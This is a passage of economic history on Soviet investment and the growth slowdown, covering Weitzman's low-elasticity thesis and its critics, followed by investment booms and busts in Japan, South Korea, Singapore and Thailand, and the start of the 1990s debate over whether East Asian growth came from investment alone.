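Consumption, in which Ofer includes free education and health care, had been 73 percent of GNP in 1928. Households' own purchases came to about 50 percent, compared with 60 to 65 percent in a typical Western country. Defence spending explains a good part of that gap. Allen cites CIA estimates that defence took 12 percent of GNP in 1966–70 and 16 percent in 1981–85, close to Ofer's figures.

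On Ofer's measures, the Soviet investment rate was about 30 percent of GNP, including 2 or 3 percent for inventories, and never reached the 35 to 45 percent that writers often cite. This rate is comparable to other countries' gross capital formation. Adding research and development, which statisticians now treat as investment, brings the total to about a third. Popov's *Life Cycle of the Centrally Planned Economy* shows the investment share rising from 15 percent in 1950 to a little over 30 percent in 1985. Allen's estimates, which rely on the Penn World Table, are the highest, but at about 36 percent in the early 1980s and 35 percent in 1989, they are still at the bottom of the commonly cited range.

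A rate of 28 percent was still unusual. Simon Kuznets, a pioneer of national accounting, put the normal rate for an advanced economy at about 20 percent. Among the countries Ofer compared, only Japan and Norway invested as much for as long. The Soviet Union also put less than 20 percent of its fixed investment into housing, compared with more than a quarter in Western Europe.

The two investment columns differ because machinery became cheaper relative to other goods, as it had in the 1930s. In constant prices, the investment share had to rise just to keep capital growing at the same pace, because the capital-output ratio was rising. The growth rates below, which Allen takes from Ofer, imply that this ratio more than tripled between 1950 and 1985.

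| Growth, % a year | 1950–60 | 1960–70 | 1970–75 | 1975–80 | 1980–85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNP | 5.7 | 5.2 | 3.7 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| Labour | 1.2 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Capital | 9.5 | 8.0 | 7.9 | 6.8 | 6.3 |
| Total factor productivity | 1.6 | 1.5 | 0.0 | −0.4 | −0.5 |

At these rates, after 35 years the economy would have almost 15 times as much capital and 60 percent more labour, but only a little over four times as much output. With investment at 28 percent of GNP, the incremental capital-output ratio (investment's share of GNP divided by the growth rate) rose from about 5 in the 1960s to 14 in the early 1980s.

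Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output growth that growth in capital, labour and, in this table, land does not account for. Its fall from 1.5 percent to −0.5 percent makes up 2.0 points of the 3.2-point drop in output growth since the 1960s. The TFP figures, which suggest that the country stopped getting better at using what it had, depend on an assumption about how easily machines can replace workers. In 1970 the American economist Martin Weitzman argued that this assumption was wrong for the Soviet Union.

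### Weitzman and diminishing returns

Growth accountants usually assume a Cobb-Douglas production function, in which the share of income that capital earns stays the same however much capital there is. Weitzman tried a more general function on Soviet industrial data:

Y = A [hK^(−ρ) + (1 − h)L^(−ρ)]^(−1/ρ)

Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and A is the level of technology. The weight of capital in production is h, which lies between 0 and 1, and a higher ρ makes it harder to replace workers with machines. The elasticity of substitution, σ, equals 1/(1 + ρ). It is the percentage by which cost-minimising firms raise their capital per worker when wages rise by 1 percent relative to the cost of capital. As ρ approaches 0, σ approaches 1 and the function approaches the Cobb-Douglas form. As ρ becomes very large, σ approaches 0, and every machine needs a fixed number of workers.

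Weitzman estimated h at 0.639 and ρ at 1.48, so σ was about 0.4. To see what a low elasticity does, suppose that capital doubles while labour and technology stay the same, and that capital earns a third of income at the start. If σ is 1, output rises by a factor of 2^(1/3), or 1.26. If σ is 0.4, ρ is 1.5 and the factor is [⅓ × 2^(−1.5) + ⅔]^(−1/1.5), or 1.18. The gap widens with every further doubling. (The last column starts with capital earning 80 percent of income.)

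| Rise in output, % | σ = 1, initial share ⅓ | σ = 0.4, initial share ⅓ | σ = 0.4, initial share 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling of capital | 26 | 18 | 62 |
| Second doubling | 26 | 7 | 37 |
| Third doubling | 26 | 3 | 18 |

In the middle column, no amount of capital could raise output by more than 31 percent. The last column follows the same curve but starts two doublings earlier, when capital is still scarce and very productive. It fits the Soviet Union better, where capital per worker rose roughly ninefold between 1950 and 1985, slightly more than three doublings. Weitzman's estimates imply that capital's share of income in Soviet industry was 80 percent in 1950 and 27 percent in 1978. So a single mechanism produces both the fast growth and the slowdown. In his estimates, technology kept improving by about 2 percent a year, with no sign of slowing.

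Soviet factories' reports of growing labor shortages fit this idea. Allen cites figures showing that the share of first-shift jobs left unfilled rose from 1 percent in 1960 to 4.9 percent in 1970 and 12.2 percent in 1985. In the 1970s a research director at Gosplan reported that 10 to 12 percent of newly added capital stood unused because there was nobody to operate it. Villages had supplied new industrial workers for decades, but by about 1970 that reserve had run out.

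Allen also put Weitzman's function into Solow's growth model, using historical investment rates and 3 percent annual depreciation, and leaving out the Second World War. The simulated economy grows quickly, slows when the real one did and ends within 10 percent of actual GDP per head in 1989. I don't find the fit very reassuring, because the exercise holds A constant. That implies no technical progress in 61 years, which is hard to believe of a country that went from horse-drawn ploughs to space stations.

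*The Soviet Economic Decline* (Easterly and Fischer, 1995) found that Soviet growth between 1960 and 1989 was the worst in the world, given how much the country invested and how well it educated its people. Capital grew faster than output in the Soviet Union, but it did in Japan and South Korea too, so this alone could not explain the poor Soviet growth. Easterly and Fischer concluded that the difference was that the Soviet economy had more trouble replacing labour with capital (a low elasticity of substitution). This made returns to capital fall unusually fast, while growth in total factor productivity stayed roughly constant.

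### An error in the estimates

Beare (2008), in *The Soviet Economic Decline Revisited*, found a mistake in Easterly and Fischer's study. Their equation let the rate of technical progress differ between decades, but it also made the level of technology jump whenever the rate changed. Suppose technology improves by 3 percent a year for ten years and then by 2 percent. It should keep the gains from the first decade and grow more slowly afterwards. Their equation instead calculates its level as if the rate had been 2 percent all along, so the level drops by about 10 percent when the rate changes. Soviet output had no such jumps. The equation could therefore fit the data only if the rates for different decades were almost equal, which made productivity growth look constant whether or not it was.

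Saul (2017), in *Low elasticity of substitution or extensive growth?*, reports that the correction raises the estimated elasticity of substitution from 0.37 to 0.75, with much larger standard errors. With the correction, estimated technical progress falls from 2.9 percent a year in the 1950s to 1.35 percent in the 1960s, 0.61 percent in the 1970s and −0.14 percent in the 1980s. This looks a lot like the conventional story of failing productivity.

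Easterly and Fischer (2008) accepted the criticism in *Reply to Brendan Beare* and tried a version in which technical progress changes smoothly. They still got a low elasticity, but according to Saul they now also got a steep fall in productivity growth. Saul then replaced the CIA's output and labour series with those of the Conference Board, an American research organisation, and got an elasticity of 0.69. Fixing one line of an equation moves the estimate from 0.37 to 0.75, and changing the data moves it to 0.69, so the estimate is weak evidence by itself.

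### Why national totals cannot settle the question

The two explanations leave almost the same trace in the data. If capital per worker grows at a steady rate n, output per worker after t years is approximately

ln(Y/L) = constant + (g + αn)t − ½α(1 − α)ρn²t²

where ln is the natural logarithm, g is the rate of technical progress and α is capital's initial share of income. (The approximation holds over a decade or so.) A low elasticity means a large ρ, and it affects the path mainly through the t² term, which makes growth slow down over time. Technical progress that gradually weakens also adds a negative t² term. A statistician can estimate the total, but not how much of it belongs to each cause.

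Soviet capital per worker grew by an average of 6.4 percent a year. At that rate, if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor (σ) is 0.4 and capital's initial share of income is a third, capital's contribution to growth falls from 2.1 percentage points to 1.0 within ten years. If σ is 1, an equal slowdown in technology's contribution would produce the same output figures. To distinguish the two explanations, we would need capital per worker to grow very fast in some years and barely at all in others, but in the Soviet Union it grew quickly throughout.

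Estimates of Soviet productivity growth depend heavily on how much output extra capital is assumed to add. From 1980 to 1985, output grew by 2.0 percent a year and labour by 0.7 percent. If extra capital added nothing, productivity must have grown by about 1.3 percent a year, which would be respectable for a rich country. The conventional calculation gives −0.5 percent. Bergson recalculated productivity growth for the Soviet economy excluding most services, assuming a 12 percent return on capital. With an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour of 1, productivity growth fell from 3.6 percent a year in the 1950s to 0.3 percent in 1970–75. With an elasticity of 0.5, it fell only from 1.4 to 0.5 percent.

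A record of what capital earned would help a great deal in estimating σ. If σ was 0.4, the return must have collapsed, whereas if σ was 1, it would have fallen only as fast as output per unit of capital. Bergson calculated that estimates like Weitzman's imply returns in Soviet industry of between 38 and 199 percent in 1950, and 6 percent in 1969. Ofer found a fall plausible, but not such a steep one. Soviet accounts can't settle how far returns fell, because planners set profits as a markup on production costs until 1966–67, and after that charged firms a flat 6 percent on their assets.

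The capital figures could also be wrong. Some economists believe that Soviet statisticians missed a lot of inflation in the price of machinery and buildings, in which case much of the investment they reported in the 1970s and 1980s never happened. Allen adjusted for one estimate of this inflation and found that the adjustment made no important difference. However, Vonyó and Klein (2019), in *Why Did Socialist Economies Fail?*, re-estimated the capital stocks of Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland and found that real investment was much lower than the official figures, and that the exaggeration grew over time. On their estimates, slow growth of equipment and labour explains more of the failure of the 1980s than earlier studies had found. Their study does not cover the Soviet Union, but these countries planned their economies and compiled statistics in similar ways.

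### What Japan, coal and steel add

Allen thinks the low elasticity is an illusion, and his first evidence is Japan. In 1950 Japan was poorer than the Soviet Union and invested less, 17 percent of GDP against 22 percent. By 1989 Japan's rate had risen to 38 percent and the Soviet rate to 35 percent. Japan ended up with almost twice as much capital per head, so if accumulating capital had held back growth, it should have held back Japan's first. Instead, Japan's output per head was two and a half times the Soviet level.

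This comparison shows that a high investment rate was not enough to stop growth. It is weaker evidence about substitution, because Japanese firms may have been better at designing machines that needed fewer workers. Allen takes an elasticity of substitution of 1 or more as typical of advanced market economies, but that benchmark is also uncertain. Pereira, in *Empirical Essays on the Elasticity of Substitution, Technical Change, and Economic Growth*, finds that the elasticities of Japan, Britain and the United States all differ from 1 and change over time. For the Soviet Union, *Capital-Labour Substitution and Slowdown in Soviet Economic Growth* (1990) estimates an elasticity that is below 1 and falling quite rapidly. Either Soviet machines were getting harder to run with fewer people, or the estimate reflects worsening waste.

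Figures for single industries are more informative. According to Allen, the coal industry's capital stock grew by 62 percent and its workforce by 25 percent between 1975 and 1985, while its output grew by 4 percent. No elasticity of substitution can explain this, because an industry with at least 25 percent more of both inputs, unchanged technology and equally good deposits should produce at least 25 percent more, even if machines can't replace workers at all.

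Steel is a less clear case. Its capital grew by 55 percent, employment by 9 percent and output by 10 percent. We would expect roughly these figures if every machine needed a fixed crew and the extra machines stood idle, but also if the money was badly spent, and Allen has good evidence that much of it was.

In the 1960s and 1970s the Soviet Union built eight large steel mills on new sites, which supplied five-eighths of the increase in steel output between 1960 and 1980. Planners then shifted investment towards old mills, some dating from the nineteenth century, and the share of iron and steel investment spent on modernising and expanding existing plants rose from 60 to 80 percent. Gosplan's own studies found that adding capacity at an old mill cost 55 percent more than building it on a new site. Modernisation did not save labour either. Plants in the Russian republic that were modernised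 in the early 1970s increased their workforces by 18 percent.

Developing Siberia was the other drain on investment. As accessible deposits in the European part of the country ran down, the government replaced them with remote ones instead of importing. Miners had to remove 5 tons of rock for each ton of commercial iron ore in 1977 and 8 tons in 1982. Energy's share of industrial investment, excluding pipelines, rose from 28 percent in 1975 to 39 percent in 1985. Using less energy would have been cheaper, but most farms, homes and factories had no meters. In 1980 the Soviet economy burned 0.95 tons of oil equivalent per $1,000 of GDP, while Canada, which is about as cold, burned 0.74. By 1988 the Canadian figure had fallen to 0.64 and the Soviet figure had risen to 0.99.

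Allen concludes that managers carried out their orders and that the orders were bad. I think the managers' incentives were also a problem. In his account of the steel industry, planners could not check what a modernised plant was capable of, so managers used the investment money to hoard equipment and workers for future targets.

### Defence and innovation

Defence spending competed with investment for resources, but the sums were too small to explain the slowdown on their own. The defence burden rose by about 4 percent of GNP between the late 1960s and the early 1980s. Allen calculated that investing all of that instead would have raised the investment rate from 36 to 40 percent. Easterly and Fischer found some evidence that defence "modestly contributed" to the decline, as summarised in the World Bank's *The Soviet Economic Decline Dataset*.

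The military may have done more damage by taking engineers. The number of new technologies that civilian industry brought into use each year fell between the 1960s and 1985, while defence ministries took most of the additional research staff. Allen calculates that if this diversion caused the whole fall in TFP growth, the Cold War accounts for over half of the slowdown. That is a strong assumption, and the calculation also relies on conventional TFP figures that Allen himself doubts.

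Sovietologists more often blamed the way the system handled innovation. A factory manager's bonus depended on meeting the current year's output target, and switching to a new product or process slowed production for a while. Leonid Brezhnev complained that managers avoided innovation "as the devil shies away from incense". Research institutes were separate from the factories, chose projects without consulting them and often delivered designs that nobody could use.

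Managers' incentives alone don't explain the timing of the slowdown, because managers had faced the same incentives in the 1950s, when productivity was growing well. Ofer argues that these incentives did much more harm after 1970 because the economy had changed. In the early decades, the country could copy Western technology cheaply, and planners had only a limited range of products to coordinate. Copying and coordination both became harder as the economy grew more complex. Popov's figures are roughly consistent with this account. They show TFP growing by 0.6 percent a year in the 1930s and by a peak of 2.8 percent a year in the 1950s, after which growth slowed in every decade.

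Poor innovation could also have caused the low elasticity. A country short of workers needs machines that save labour. If its engineers keep designing equipment that needs as many operators as before, new factories will be short of workers, and a statistician will measure a low elasticity of substitution. By 1983 Weitzman accepted that the aggregate data could not distinguish between his explanation and the conventional one, and that both investment policy and unsuccessful research were to blame. That seems about right to me, because coal shows that something other than substitution went wrong, and the unfilled jobs show that capital was growing faster than labour.

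### What kept the rate high

The Soviet government could keep investing at this rate because it did not depend on lenders or on households' willingness to save. It set wages and prices, and collected the difference as taxes and company profits. It also covered the losses of failing factories to keep them open, so a failed project did not bring down a bank or frighten investors away.

Consumption also grew fast enough to make the sacrifice tolerable. Between 1950 and 1980 household consumption per head rose slightly faster than in Western Europe, although from a much lower base. In 1976 Soviet consumption per head was a little over a third of the American level, while GNP per head was 45 percent of the American level. When growth slowed, planners cut the production of consumer goods first. Workers then had money but little to spend it on, and Ofer thinks this weakened their motivation and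 slowed growth further.

By then the extra investment was adding very little to growth. Soviet fixed investment exceeded Kuznets's norm by about 8 percent of GNP. At the 12 percent return that Western analysts usually assumed, this would add about 1 percentage point to annual growth, and at 6 percent only half a point. Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, wanted growth of at least 4 percent a year and tried to get it by reorganising the economy. No famine or banking crisis had forced the investment rate down, and in Allen's figures it was still 35 percent in 1989, two years before the country broke up.

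## Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Southeast Asia from 1955 to 1998: how high rates were reached and how they ended

In 1989, the Soviet Union was still investing about 35 percent of its GDP, while South Korea was investing 37 percent and Japan and Singapore 34 percent each. The three Asian countries had reached these rates without requisitioning grain, and their consumption per person was perhaps three times what it had been a generation earlier. But none of them sustained its highest rates. Japan's rate began to fall after 1973, South Korea's dropped by more than nine percentage points in 1998, and Singapore's fell after 2000.

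The table gives gross capital formation as a percentage of GDP, from World Bank series that IndexMundi's *Japan*, IndexMundi's *Korea* and IndexMundi's *Singapore* repost.

| | Japan | South Korea | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | – | 10.5 | 11.3 |
| 1970 | 41.1 | 26.3 | 38.2 |
| 1975 | 34.5 | 28.5 | 38.8 |
| 1980 | 34.0 | 34.0 | 45.0 |
| 1985 | 30.0 | 32.3 | 41.1 |
| 1990 | 34.5 | 39.6 | 35.7 |
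| 1996 | 32.0 | 39.4 | 35.0 |
| 1998 | 29.6 | 27.8 | 31.5 |
| 2003 | 25.7 | 32.3 | 17.2 |
| Peak | 41.1 (1970) | 41.2 (1991) | 46.9 (1984) |
| Years above 35% | 1970–74 | 1979, 1989–97 | 1970–87 and six later years |

The Japanese series starts in 1970, so it leaves out the earlier rise in the investment rate. In the Penn World Table data that FRED publishes as *Share of Gross Capital Formation at Current Purchasing Power Parities for Japan*, the rate was 14 percent of GDP in 1950 and 17 percent in 1955. South Korea's rate was 13 percent in 1955, according to FRED's matching series.

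These earlier figures use international prices instead of each country's own, which makes a large difference for Singapore. FRED's series puts Singapore's rate at 46 percent in 1960 and 68 percent in 1982, while the World Bank's figures for those years are 11 and 46 percent. In FRED's series, the rate was no higher in 1990 than in 1960. Singapore's own prices are the better guide to what its people gave up, because those are the prices they paid.

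### How consumption grew while its share fell

Consumption can grow quickly even as its share of output falls, if output grows fast enough. An economy that produces 100 and consumes 70 will produce 317 after 15 years of 8 percent annual growth. If the consumption share has fallen to 55 percent by then, consumption is 174, about 2.5 times its starting level. That is growth of 6.3 percent a year.

If output grows by only 2 percent a year, the same fall in the share leaves total consumption just 6 percent higher after 15 years. If the population also grows by 1 percent a year, consumption per person falls by 9 percent over that period.

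How quickly consumption's share of output falls also matters. For consumption to hold steady while its share drops from 70 to 55 percent, output has to grow by 27 percent. Over 15 years, that requires growth of 1.6 percent a year, which most developing countries can manage. Over two years, the time China's leaders allowed themselves in the Great Leap Forward, it requires 13 percent a year.

The same arithmetic gives rough estimates for the three countries. The consumption shares here include government consumption.

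| | Output per head, end ÷ start | Consumption, % of GDP | Consumption per head, end ÷ start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1955–73 | 4.6 | 83 to 60 | 3.3 |
| South Korea, 1960–88 | 5.1 | 99 to 59 | 3.0 |
| Singapore, 1960–90 | 5.4 | 100 to 50 | 2.7 |

Japan's output per head comes from its Ministry of Finance, whose figures show real national expenditure per person rising from 144,500 yen in 1955 to 668,700 yen in 1973. The estimates for South Korea and Singapore are based on growth of 8 percent a year, the average Kasa gives for several East Asian economies over 30 years, adjusted for population growth. The consumption shares for South Korea, and for Japan in 1973, are the share of GDP left after subtracting domestic saving, using the World Bank's series for each country. Japan's 1955 share is what was left after subtracting investment. For Singapore, the table uses the deliberately pessimistic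 assumption that the share halved.

These estimates are imprecise, but even if they are off by a fairly large amount, consumption per head still more than doubled. By contrast, economists dispute whether Soviet household consumption per head rose at all in the 1930s.

Japan's Ministry of Finance says wages also rose in small companies and on farms, where productivity was still low, and that this pushed up consumer prices. Japanese households didn't have to cut back even at the height of an investment boom. *Japan's Postwar Economy* reports that consumption rose by 4.7 percent in 1956, when domestic investment drove the economy.

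### Japan's savers, companies and banks

Japan paid for nearly all its investment out of its own saving. In 1970 it saved 42.2 percent of GDP and invested 41.1 percent. Even in 1974, after oil prices had quadrupled, saving fell short of investment by just over one percentage point.

Some of the money came from household savings, which the state worked hard to attract. Garon (2011), in *Postwar Japan's National Salvation*, places Japan in a long international history of governments encouraging small savers through post offices, school savings programmes and public campaigns. Japanese postal deposits went into the Fiscal Investment and Loan Program, which, according to the Ministry of Finance, the government set up after the peace treaty with the Allies. The program financed public corporations, such as those that run subways and airports.

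Companies also saved. In the finance ministry's figures, corporate income rose from 7.9 percent of national income in 1955 to 15.5 percent in 1970, which gave firms more profit to reinvest. Banks supplied much of the rest of the money for investment. Officials held deposit rates down, a form of financial repression in which savers in effect subsidised borrowers, and steered some of the cheap credit towards industries they favoured.

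Japan's planning was very different from the Soviet Union's. *Japan's High-Growth Postwar Period* (Yoshioka and Kawasaki, 2016) describes the country's economic plans as indicative. They helped ministries coordinate their policies and gave private firms information as a guideline, but the firms made their own decisions. Private investment shrank in 1958, grew by 41 percent in 1960, 37 percent in 1961 and 3 percent in 1962, and shrank again in 1965, so it was not following a steady plan.

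### Japan's long decline after 1973

Japan's investment rate fell from 40 percent in 1973 to 34.5 percent in 1975 and 30 percent in 1985. Real investment shrank for two years after the oil shock and did not pass its 1973 level until 1978.

Japan also needed less investment as its growth slowed. Output grew by an average of 10 percent a year between 1956 and 1973, but by only about 4 percent a year in the 1980s. In Solow's model, with depreciation of 5 percent, an economy that has to invest 40 percent of its output to keep its capital-output ratio constant at the faster growth rate needs to invest only 24 percent at the slower one. Japan was still investing between 30 and 34 percent. Its capital stock therefore kept growing faster than its output, which tends to push returns down.

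Land and share prices then boomed in the late 1980s. Firms expected fast growth to continue and borrowed heavily to add capital and financial assets, and the investment rate rose back to 34.5 percent in 1990. But growth in output per person fell to around half a percent a year in the 1990s.

Hayashi and Prescott (2002), in *The 1990s in Japan*, attributed the country's stagnation to low productivity growth. When they put the actual path of productivity into a standard growth model, it reproduced the lost decade well. Many economists instead blamed the banks, which had lent against land and cut their lending once its price collapsed. But Hayashi and Prescott found that companies of all sizes could still finance their investments, and saw no evidence that firms passed up profitable projects because they couldn't raise money.

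In an earlier conference draft, Hayashi and Prescott estimate that Japan's growth in total factor productivity dropped from about 2 percent a year to almost nothing after 1991. The after-tax return on corporate capital, about 6 percent in the late 1980s, fell by about 2 percentage points, while capital rose relative to output. Firms made up for lost bank loans by selling land and running down the financial assets they had bought in the boom. Hayashi and Prescott also compared cities and prefectures and found only a weak link between changes in bank lending and changes in employment.

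There was some evidence against the banks, though. Small firms' only outside source of funds was bank loans, and the draft cites other studies that found a credit crunch in 1997 and 1998. The growth model also takes productivity as given, so it can't explain why productivity stalled. If customers stop buying and a factory runs at half speed, measured productivity falls even though the workers' know-how hasn't changed. Some of what Hayashi and Prescott call low productivity growth could therefore be the result of weak demand.

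On either account, Japan drove returns down without raising its investment rate, by continuing to invest around 30 percent of GDP for most of the 1990s, after growth had nearly stopped. Ramaswamy, interviewed in *Japan*, contrasts the country with Sweden and Britain, where consumer spending collapsed after a bubble burst. In Japan, consumption held up and business investment fell instead. The overall investment rate dropped below 30 percent in 1998 and reached 22.6 percent in 2010. The limit Japan met was economic, and it took more than three decades to bring the rate down from its peak.

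### South Korea's borrowed start

In 1960 South Korea's households and government consumed 99 percent of GDP, leaving almost no domestic saving. The country could invest 10.5 percent of GDP only because it imported far more than it exported. Foreign resources covered just over half of Korean investment in the 1960s and 22 percent in the 1970s. Much of this funding was American aid at first, and foreign loans later took its place. By 1988 South Korea was saving 41 percent of GDP, 6 percentage points more than it invested.

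Foreign money financed much of South Korea's early investment, but the country reached its highest investment rates only after domestic saving had grown enough to cover most of the total. Domestic saving paid for barely half of investment in 1968, when investment was 27 percent of GDP, and four-fifths in 1979, when it was 37 percent.

The government controlled where much of this money went. It had taken over the main banks in the early 1960s and used them to make policy loans to firms in chosen industries, often at interest rates below inflation. It also guaranteed companies' foreign borrowing. In 1973 President Park Chung-hee launched a drive into steel, shipbuilding, machinery, chemicals and electronics. Real investment more than quadrupled between 1972 and 1979, and the investment rate rose from 21.5 to 37.5 percent of GDP.

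The drive ended in a slump. In 1980, after a second oil shock and Park's assassination, real investment fell by 16 percent, and it did not pass its 1979 level until 1983. But the steelworks and shipyards later became large exporters, so economists still argue over whether the drive was worth its cost.

Economists have also argued over how much credit the government deserves for South Korea's growth. *Saving and investment* (Hopf, 2009) reviews the debate. In 1978 Anne Krueger argued that South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Hong Kong had grown quickly because their governments interfered little. Alice Amsden showed in 1989 that the Korean government had intervened far more than economists had realised. Robert Wade argued that the governments of Japan, South Korea and Taiwan put great effort into raising and steering investment, and that they led the market instead of following it. He also observed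 that they paid little attention to using resources more efficiently. A government that rewards expansion and neglects efficiency will get a high investment rate, but it may be slow to find out which projects were bad.

South Korea invested more than 35 percent of GDP every year from 1989 to 1997. By then private conglomerates were making more of the investment decisions, and they were again borrowing abroad.

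### Singapore's compulsory saving

Singapore invested a larger share of GDP than South Korea or Japan, and did so for longer, averaging 38 percent from 1970 to 2000. It is also the clearest case of forced saving outside the planned economies.

Singapore's main instrument was the Central Provident Fund, a compulsory savings scheme that began in 1955. Workers and employers both pay into an account in the worker's name. Country Studies reports that contributions gradually rose to 50 percent of the gross wage, split equally between the two. On a wage of $1,000, the employer spent $1,250, of which the worker took home $750 and the other $500, or two-fifths, went into the fund. The government cut the rate to 35 percent in 1986, after a recession, and a year later set a long-term target of 40 percent.

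Singapore's Central Provident Fund paid for much of the country's development, especially public housing. But it added less each year, after withdrawals, than its reputation suggests. *Selected Indicators of Singapore's Central Provident Fund, 1983-1999* reports that contributions exceeded withdrawals by S$2.8 billion in 1983, equal to 16 percent of that year's investment. By 1987 the excess had shrunk to S$149 million, or less than 1 percent of investment. These figures understate the fund's role, because members could withdraw savings to buy flats, and that money helped pay for construction. Even so, the fund can't account for most of Singapore's saving in the late 1980s.

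Much of the rest belonged to the state. Hopf cites Mukul Asher's finding that taxes brought in only 15 to 18 percent of GDP in the 1990s, while total government revenue reached 37 percent in 1997. Hopf estimates that the government controlled the equivalent of at least 80 percent of national saving between 1965 and 1999, counting both its own surpluses and the private savings it handled. It made the final investment decision for about two-thirds of that money and passed the rest on to others.

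Compulsion was only part of the explanation. In Hopf's statistical analysis, fast-rising incomes raised saving the most, followed by the Provident Fund. When required contributions rose, people at first saved less voluntarily, but in the long run the fund raised total saving. As the share of children in the population fell, more people were earning and fewer depended on them, which raised voluntary saving early on. Hopf concludes that by the 1990s Singapore was saving roughly what one would expect of a successful Asian economy in its circumstances, and that only the speed of the change in the first decade after independence was extraordinary.

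Singapore courted foreign investors even though it saved so much itself. Kasa reports that in the 1980s they supplied about a quarter of fixed investment and over 60 percent of investment in manufacturing. Singapore did not need their money, since by the late 1980s it was saving more than it invested at home, and according to Hopf, public investment went largely overseas. What it gained from foreign investors was factories, along with the technology and customers that came with them.

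### The collapse of 1997 and 1998

Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and South Korea entered 1997 with high saving, low inflation and sound public finances. Thailand saved 36.7 percent of its GDP in 1996, according to the World Bank series in IndexMundi's *Thailand*. It invested even more and borrowed the difference from abroad. The International Monetary Fund noted in December 1997 that it had seemed "quite natural" for foreign capital to finance a significant part of the region's investment.

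The lending caused trouble because much of it was short-term and in dollars, and the borrowers were mostly private banks and companies. For example, a Thai developer might borrow $100 million for one year, when a dollar costs 25 baht, to build an office tower that will take ten years to pay for itself. The developer owes 2.5 billion baht and expects to renew the loan every year. If lenders refuse to renew, the developer has to buy dollars at the same time as everyone else in that position, and the baht falls. At 50 baht to the dollar, the debt is 5 billion baht but the rent still comes in baht, so a project that was sound can be bankrupt within a year.

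The World Bank's *Global economic prospects and the developing countries 1998 1999* calculates that private capital flows to these four countries and the Philippines swung from inflow to outflow between 1996 and 1997, a change of more than $100 billion, or 11 percent of the five countries' GDP. Currencies fell steeply and interest rates jumped.

| Investment, % of GDP | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
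| Thailand, all fixed investment | 43.7 (end of 1996) | 18.5 (early 1999) |
| Thailand, private fixed investment | 31.2 (1996) | 12.4 (1998) |
| South Korea, gross capital formation | 39.4 (1996) | 27.8 (1998) |

The quarterly figures for total Thai fixed investment come from TheGlobalEconomy's *Thailand*, and those for private investment come from IndexMundi. Malaysia's investment rate fell from above 40 percent to below 30, and Indonesia's roughly halved. South Korea's real investment shrank by 28 percent in 1998 alone.

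The withdrawal of foreign money directly explains less than half of the Thai collapse. A country that saves 37 percent of its GDP and borrows another 5 percent from abroad can invest 42 percent. If foreign lenders stop lending and withdraw 6 percent of GDP, it can still invest 31 percent. Thai fixed investment fell by 25 points instead of 11 because developers with half-empty towers and manufacturers with debts they could not repay had no reason to build more, and banks would not lend to them.

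Firms in different countries had built different things before the crisis. UNCTAD, the United Nations body for trade and development, describes a speculative surge in Thai property, while South Korean manufacturers had added too much capacity by pursuing export market share at the expense of profit. The danger from short-term debt also varied. Malaysia had more than enough foreign reserves to cover its short-term debt, but its investment collapsed too. A country that can pay its short-term foreign creditors can still be hurt when foreigners sell its shares and its neighbours stop buying its goods.

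Investment also recovered differently in South Korea and Thailand. South Korean real investment passed its 1996 level in 2000, and for the next 20 years the investment rate stayed between 29 and 34 percent, close to its level in the early 1980s. The crisis seems to have removed only the extra investment of the 1990s boom. Thai private fixed investment was 32 percent of GDP in 1995 and has never recovered to much above 21 percent since the crisis. This suggests that more of Thailand's boom than South Korea's had depended on rising property prices and easy foreign credit.

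### Why Singapore's rate lasted longer

Singapore's investment rate also fell in 1998, from 38.2 to 31.5 percent of GDP, but by 2000 it had risen to 35.2 percent. Singapore was a net lender to the rest of the world, so it could finance its investment without relying on foreign banks to renew their loans. The foreign money it took in was largely direct investment in assets such as chip factories, which companies can't withdraw quickly. Provident Fund contributions also continued because the law required them.

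Compulsory saving didn't guarantee high domestic investment, however. The investment rate dropped by ten percentage points between 1984 and 1986, when the government decided that labour costs were too high and cut employers' contributions. It fell much further after 2000. A worldwide slump in electronics hit Singapore's exports in 2001, and by 2003 investment had halved in money terms and stood at 17.2 percent of GDP. It later recovered, but only to between 22 and 30 percent. Lenders hadn't forced the decline. Singaporeans still saved a great deal, but more of the money went abroad.

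### Exports and imported machines

East Asian governments pushed up investment and directed credit, as Soviet planners had, but their economies were open to trade. In Feldman's model of the Soviet economy, a country that wants more machines must first build factories that make machines, and consumers must wait for more goods. A country that exports can instead sell shirts and buy looms with the proceeds. It gets new machines at once, its shirt factories keep growing, and the looms incorporate the latest foreign technology.

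This route depends on foreign customers and on earning enough foreign currency. The Japanese Ministry of Finance's *1955-1959* states that postwar growth clearly depended on expanding world trade. In the boom year of 1956, Japan's exports rose by 20 percent and its imports by 40 percent, which no country can keep up for long unless someone lends it the difference.

Governments could also judge from export sales whether companies made good products. A Korean shipyard, for example, had to sell to foreign owners who could order from Japan instead. South Korea used this information by favouring successful exporters when it allocated credit. Soviet planners lacked such information because factories met their targets by delivering goods to buyers who had no alternative.

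But export sales are a poor test of whether an investment was worth making. Suppose a company borrows $1 billion at a subsidised 4 percent, builds a plant and earns $50 million a year before interest. It can pay its lenders, undercut its foreign rivals and report rising exports. If the same capital would have earned 10 percent elsewhere, the country gives up $50 million a year by building the plant, but the export figures don't show this. Many South Korean manufacturers were in roughly this position by 1997.

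## The 1990s dispute over whether East Asian growth came from investment alone

In the early 1990s most economists believed that Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan had grown quickly because their productivity had risen quickly. Alwyn Young, an economist then at MIT, checked this against the four economies' censuses and national accounts. He found very fast growth in capital, schooling and the number of people at work, but mostly ordinary growth in productivity. If he was right, the high investment rates had produced growth that could not last. Economists argued about his figures for more than a decade, largely over whether the return on capital in Singapore had really collapsed.

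### How growth accounting works

Growth accounting splits an economy's growth between its inputs and everything else:

g_TFP = g_Y − αg_K − (1 − α)g_L

Here g_Y, g_K and g_L are the growth rates of output, capital and labour, and α is capital's share of national income. Income shares serve as the weights because competitive firms pay for each input roughly what it adds to output. If capital earns half of all income, 1 percent more capital should raise output by about half a percent. Growth in total factor productivity (TFP) is the output growth that remains after subtracting the weighted growth of capital and labour.

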